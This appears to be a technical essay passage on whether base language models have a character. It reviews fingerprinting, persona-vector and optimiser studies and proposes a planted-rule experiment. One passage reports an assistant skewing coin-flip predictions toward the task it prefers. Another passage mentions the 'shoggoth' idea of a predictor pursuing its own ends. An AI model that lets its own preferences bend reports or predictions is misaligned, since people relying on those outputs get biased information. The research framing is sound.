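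A preference set by the random seed can last through training and look like a fixed trait. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded the most likely next token each time. With one seed, a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters chose the same token for 10.2% of the longest sequences, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. With another seed, the most common choice was a different token. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-style model, where no token exceeded 0.1%. Li and colleagues report that traces of these preferences survive extensive training and can be used to identify which seed a model started from. Because the preferences change with the seed, we treat them as random error here, although the paper calls them a "stable and intrinsic model identity".

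An architectural limit, such as the softmax bottleneck, should leave the same error in every run, even with unlimited data and training time. A learning bias can also persist for a very long time, so the better test is to start training from weights that already solve the problem. If the model keeps the solution, the architecture can express it, and ordinary training failed to find it.

A model that reproduces a skew in its training data has not underfit. If writers mention the oven mostly when the bread burns, a low probability for "hot" matches the corpus. Counts from the corpus will show this, as long as they include every repeat of the sources that developers used more than once in training. If the data is the cause, changing it should change the model's behaviour. In *Experiences Build Characters* (2026), further pretraining on specialist text shifted models' scores on personality tests,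 though not always in the direction the text suggested. For example, commands were nearly twice as common in the mathematical text as in the text from other fields, but the model trained on it did not score as especially extraverted.

A character should affect a model's predictions across subjects and types of cue. A gloomy model, for example, would overestimate the probability of bad outcomes in medicine, sport and business, whether the deciding cue was a single nearby word or a combination of distant ones.

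### The case for a character in base models

*On the functional self of LLMs* gives a workable definition of character as a lasting cluster of values, preferences, outlooks and habits that is distinct from both the trained assistant and any role a prompt can produce.

The strongest evidence that base models have something like a character is that a classifier can recognise their writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, had four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters continue web text, then trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each passage. It was right 87.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, used pure sampling, and their classifier distinguished six base models with 85.0% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. A classifier given only word frequencies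 reached 49.2%, so much of the signature depended on more than word choice.

Different training data cannot explain the whole signature. Suzuki and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, and a classifier identified which model had produced a text 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. With three models of the same size that differed only in their random seed, it was still right 46.1% of the time.

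Base models also represent character traits internally. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a network's hidden states that correspond to a trait, where pushing the states along the direction strengthens the trait in the output. In OLMo-3, a language model with public checkpoints, these directions existed after 0.22% of pretraining and remained largely effective for steering the finished assistant.

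*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* makes a theoretical argument that a model playing John F. Kennedy could probably infer from its own output that it isn't Kennedy, because it understands nearly every common human and programming language. By extension, a long sample from a base model might contain enough evidence for the model to predict text by a language model rather than by a person, which could produce a consistent voice that belongs to no human writer.

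The most extreme version of the view treats the predictor itself as an agent. Anthropic's post on the persona selection model describes a popular image of a language model as a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask. In the extreme version, the creature already exists before post-training and uses prediction for its own ends. Anthropic mentions this possibility only in a footnote.

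### The case against

A base model can have a recognisable style without having an outlook. In Suzuki and colleagues' experiment, the words that identified base models included markdown heading signs, the label "Category" and the string "XXXX", which often masks personal details on web pages. These reflect how developers collected and cleaned the training text.

Classifiers can also detect differences far too small to matter to a reader, because evidence accumulates over a passage. If two models differ by a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ per token, a perfect classifier that reads $n$ tokens is right with a probability of roughly

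$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n\varepsilon/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 512 tokens, an accuracy of 90% requires an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.0064 nats, just over a quarter of the divergence in the bread example. And when the models differed only in their seed, the classifier that saw only word frequencies did nearly as well as the full one (44.5% against 46.1%). Those signatures were therefore mostly small random shifts in vocabulary.

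Internal directions for traits show that a base model can represent many characters. A good predictor of human writing needs this ability, since people write differently when they are cruel or kind. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took the direction associated with the assistant persona in two post-trained models and pushed the matching base models along it. Their text increasingly read as if helpful, friendly people had written it. So the base models already contained helpful human types for post-training to build on, but the result is not evidence that one of them was the default.

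*On the functional self of LLMs* argues that there is no reason to expect a model to have a default character, because pretraining rewards accurate prediction of every writer in the corpus rather than identification with any one of them.

Anthropic reports a more direct test, using prompts in which a person promises to flip a coin and then request one of two tasks, depending on the result. One task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers and the other among those it least prefers. The person's text stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. In one example, heads led to the preferred task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, with the tasks and sides of the coin swapped, it favoured the side that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model behind it typically gave each side about 50%, as an accurate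 predictor of coin flips should.

This is good evidence that the assistant's preferences came from post-training. It is weaker evidence that the base model has no preferences, because Anthropic chose the tasks based on what the assistant likes, and a base model might prefer something else.

Questionnaire results also suggest that base models lack a lasting character, since their answers are less steady than such a character should produce. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), pretrained models' answers varied more under repeated prompting than those of instruction-tuned models on five of six traits. The pretrained models' trait scores were also less consistently related to their behaviour, although conscientiousness and agreeableness did show significant links. Base models have recognisable habits, but nobody has shown that these habits form a coherent outlook.

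### Assistants mistaken for base models

Much of what people describe as the character of language models comes from post-training. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) found in *Same Voice, Different Lab* that assistants from different companies have strikingly similar personalities, and attributed this to a tacit agreement among developers about how an assistant should behave.

Text that a post-trained model generates without its chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, may be poor evidence about its base model. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think about?*, removed the template from sixteen models and gave them short neutral openings such as "Actually,". The GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. Llama models wrote more fiction and philosophy, and Qwen models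 often produced multiple-choice questions. Kwon and Zou suggest that such output reflects the distribution a model acquired in training. But the models were post-trained, in some cases on a great deal of code, mathematics or exam material, so these preferences may come from post-training.

The method sometimes seems to work. Without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and completed the file, much as a base model might. But the coin-flip result shows that the method isn't reliable, because the assistant's preferences affected text it was supposed to continue in someone else's voice. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell the base version of a Qwen model from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy.

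Even a true base model may sometimes sound like an assistant, because newer corpora contain text by and about earlier assistants. That would be an effect of the data, and counting typical assistant phrases in the corpus should reveal it.

### How a simplicity bias can produce a voice

A simplicity bias can make a model seem to have a voice by weakening the differences between writers. Suppose half of all writers choose "begin" over "start" 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. To continue a text correctly, the model has to infer from the earlier pages which kind of writer wrote it. A model that gives equal weight to that writer's rate and the 50% average over all writers would use "begin" 70% of the time for the first group and 30% for the second.

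If this happens with hundreds of choices, imitations of different writers become more alike. A reader may think one author wrote them all, even though the model favours neither word overall and still uses "begin" exactly 50% of the time. When one phrase is the most likely choice for most writers, a decoding method that favours likely tokens will also make that phrase too common overall.

A simplicity bias narrows the gap between the two groups, whereas a character would move the average. For example, a model with a general preference for "begin" might use it 95% of the time for the first group and 15% for the second. The gap is still 80 percentage points, as in the real text, but the average has risen from 50% to 55%. The close match in overall word frequencies under pure sampling, described in the previous section, fits a narrowed gap better than a moved average. However, the models tested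 there were small, and word counts could miss an outlook that appears in ideas instead of vocabulary.

### Changing the optimiser

If a simplicity bias causes an error, weakening the bias while keeping the data and architecture the same should reduce the error. Two studies from 2026 come close to this test by changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser popular for training language models because it is fast. Most of a network's weights form matrices, and a standard decomposition splits each matrix of updates into directions with different strengths. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights furthest along the strongest directions, while Muon makes all the strengths approximately equal.

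In a simplified network without nonlinear units, gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, and each takes time inversely proportional to its strength, so a pattern with a hundredth of the strength takes a hundred times as long. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same speed. It finishes the weaker pattern in a tenth of the time it needs for the stronger one, because the weaker one has less far to go. "Simple" here means strong in the data, which isn't the same as insensitive or short to describe.

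The experiments show that losing this order has drawbacks. In one, a small transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size, such as 1, 4, 7, 2 for steps of three. It was trained on forward steps of one, two and three, but only on backward steps of one and three. When trained with ordinary gradient descent, the model could also take backward steps of two, nearly as well as forward ones, but when trained with Muon it did badly on them, apparently because it had learned the steps more separately.

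In another experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also gave the answer. When the two cues conflicted, the network trained by gradient descent mostly followed the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. When the pixel was made brighter, Muon became better than gradient descent for recognising digits alone. The cue a network neglects therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the data.

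These results show that the optimiser can change the bias, but Dragutinović and colleagues measured only accuracy and loss on artificial tasks. They did not test how well either optimiser fits the distribution of text, and they say the effects at large scale remain an open question.

In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that sharpness-aware minimisation makes the early learning times of strong and weak features more equal in a simplified attention model. At each step, this method moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours flat regions of the loss.

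The theorem doesn't quantify how much the perturbation evens out the features' learning times, and its formulas can give a very small effect. For example, a weak feature might have an eighth of a strong one's strength, with both weights starting at 0.1 and growing to 2 for the weak feature and 1 for the strong one. The weak feature then takes 67.6 times as long to learn as the strong one under gradient descent, and 66.6 times as long with half the largest perturbation the theorem allows. The learning times even out more clearly in the paper's simulations, so the theory may understate the effect later in training.

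### Repeating the examples a model learns late

Sharpness-aware training takes a lot of compute, so Gangavarapu and colleagues tried to get a similar effect by changing the training data. They briefly trained a small Pythia model on mathematics problems with worked answers and recorded how its loss on each example changed. They labelled about 38% of the examples as hard because their loss stayed high, and added extra copies of them to the training set. Then they fine-tuned four pretrained models, with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, on the enlarged set.

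Accuracy on mathematics tests rose by up to 18% in relative terms. Extra copies of randomly chosen examples made little difference, and extra copies of easy ones lowered accuracy, so longer training alone did not produce the gain. The method helped with both Muon and AdamW, a common version of Adam.

Higher accuracy doesn't mean a better fit to the text. If each hard example appears twice, hard examples rise from 38% to 55% of the training set, and a perfect learner would predict the altered set instead of the original. The experiment also can't separate complexity from rarity, because a model may learn an example late for either reason. Since the fine-tuning began with finished base models, it provides little evidence about what pretraining leaves out.

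Gangavarapu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model with a variant of sharpness-aware training gave a lower loss on held-out mathematics text than AdamW did, although the run was too slow to complete. To connect this result with simplicity bias, we would need to know whether the improvement came from the complex regularities in the text.

### A decisive experiment

A convincing test would plant artificial rules in real text, so that the experimenter knows the true probabilities but the model still has to learn them alongside ordinary language.

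Each planted passage could describe a project, such as a medical trial, a harvest or a merger, and end with "succeeded" or "failed". Four invented words appear along the way, each in one of two forms chosen at random. A label at the start shows which rule applies, and the rule makes one outcome 90% likely:

- **One cue.** The form of a single word decides the favoured outcome.
- **Two-cue parity.** The outcome depends on whether two of the words have matching forms.
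- **Four-cue parity.** It depends on whether an even number of the four words have the first form.
- **Arbitrary table.** Each of the 16 combinations has its own outcome, assigned at random, with eight successes and eight failures.

All four rules occur equally often, and both outcomes are equally common under each. Fully knowing any rule lowers the loss by the same 0.368 nats per passage, compared with giving each outcome a probability of one half. The deciding words should also be equally far from the end on average, so that the rules differ only in complexity. Separate versions of the corpus could include each rule 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 times, to compare the effect of complexity with that of frequency.

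For each version, the experimenter would train models of three sizes with three optimisers (AdamW, Muon and sharpness-aware minimisation) and five seeds, for a total of 45 runs. Each seed should use newly drawn passages and a new assignment of labels to rules, so that a sampling accident or a preference for one token isn't mistaken for a learning bias. The experimenter should compare the optimisers at the same loss on ordinary text, because models trained with a faster optimiser would otherwise have learned more of everything.

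The experiment measures the probability the model assigns to "succeeded" on new passages. The true values are 0.9 when the rule favours success and 0.1 when it favours failure. Values of 0.7 and 0.3 would indicate flattening, and 0.95 and 0.15 would indicate optimism. Success may also be more common than failure in the ordinary text, so enough sentences should be removed from half of the corpora to make the two words equally frequent.

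| Explanation | Expected result | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | More flattening for more complex rules, in the same direction in every run | An optimiser with a weaker bias |
| Random error | Misses in both directions that average out | Averaging over more runs |
| Architectural limit | The same rules fail however many examples there are, even when training starts from a solution | A different architecture |
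| Skewed data | Too much of whichever outcome is more common in the ordinary text | Balancing the two words |
| Character | Too much success, or too much failure, for every rule and subject | Neither complexity nor balancing the words |

The experimenter should report every run separately, because averages alone could mislead. If half the runs learned four-cue parity perfectly and the other half missed it completely, the average probability of the favoured outcome would be 0.7, although no single model gave that value. Which runs failed would be due to chance, but the complexity of the rule would explain why this rule produced failures and the one-cue rule did not. Qin and colleagues saw a similar split when their models settled on different grammatical rules.

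Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers rarely say before training what they expect a model to do. They could do so here, because the two notions of simplicity lead to opposite predictions. Four-cue parity is short to describe but as sensitive as possible, since changing any one cue reverses the answer. The arbitrary table takes longer to describe, but on average only about two of the four possible cue changes reverse its answer. If the bias is towards short descriptions, the models should flatten the table more than the parity rule, and if it is towards low sensitivity, they should do the opposite.
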